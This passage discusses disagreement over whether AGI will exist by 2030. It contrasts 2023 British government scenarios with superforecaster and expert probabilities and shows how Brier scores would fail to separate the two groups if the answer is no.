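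The forecasts differ most on whether AGI will exist by 2030. Two of the five British scenarios of 2023 had the top capability score, defined as initial AGI. In the tournament a year earlier, superforecasters gave a 1 per cent chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and experts gave 9 per cent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Officials were therefore asking departments to prepare for something that the most accurate generalists thought very unlikely. If Bostrom says yes, the superforecasters will score 0.98 and the experts 0.83, where lower is better, and both scores will be very poor. If he says no, they will score 0.0001 and 0.0081, a difference too small to show which group had the better judgement.
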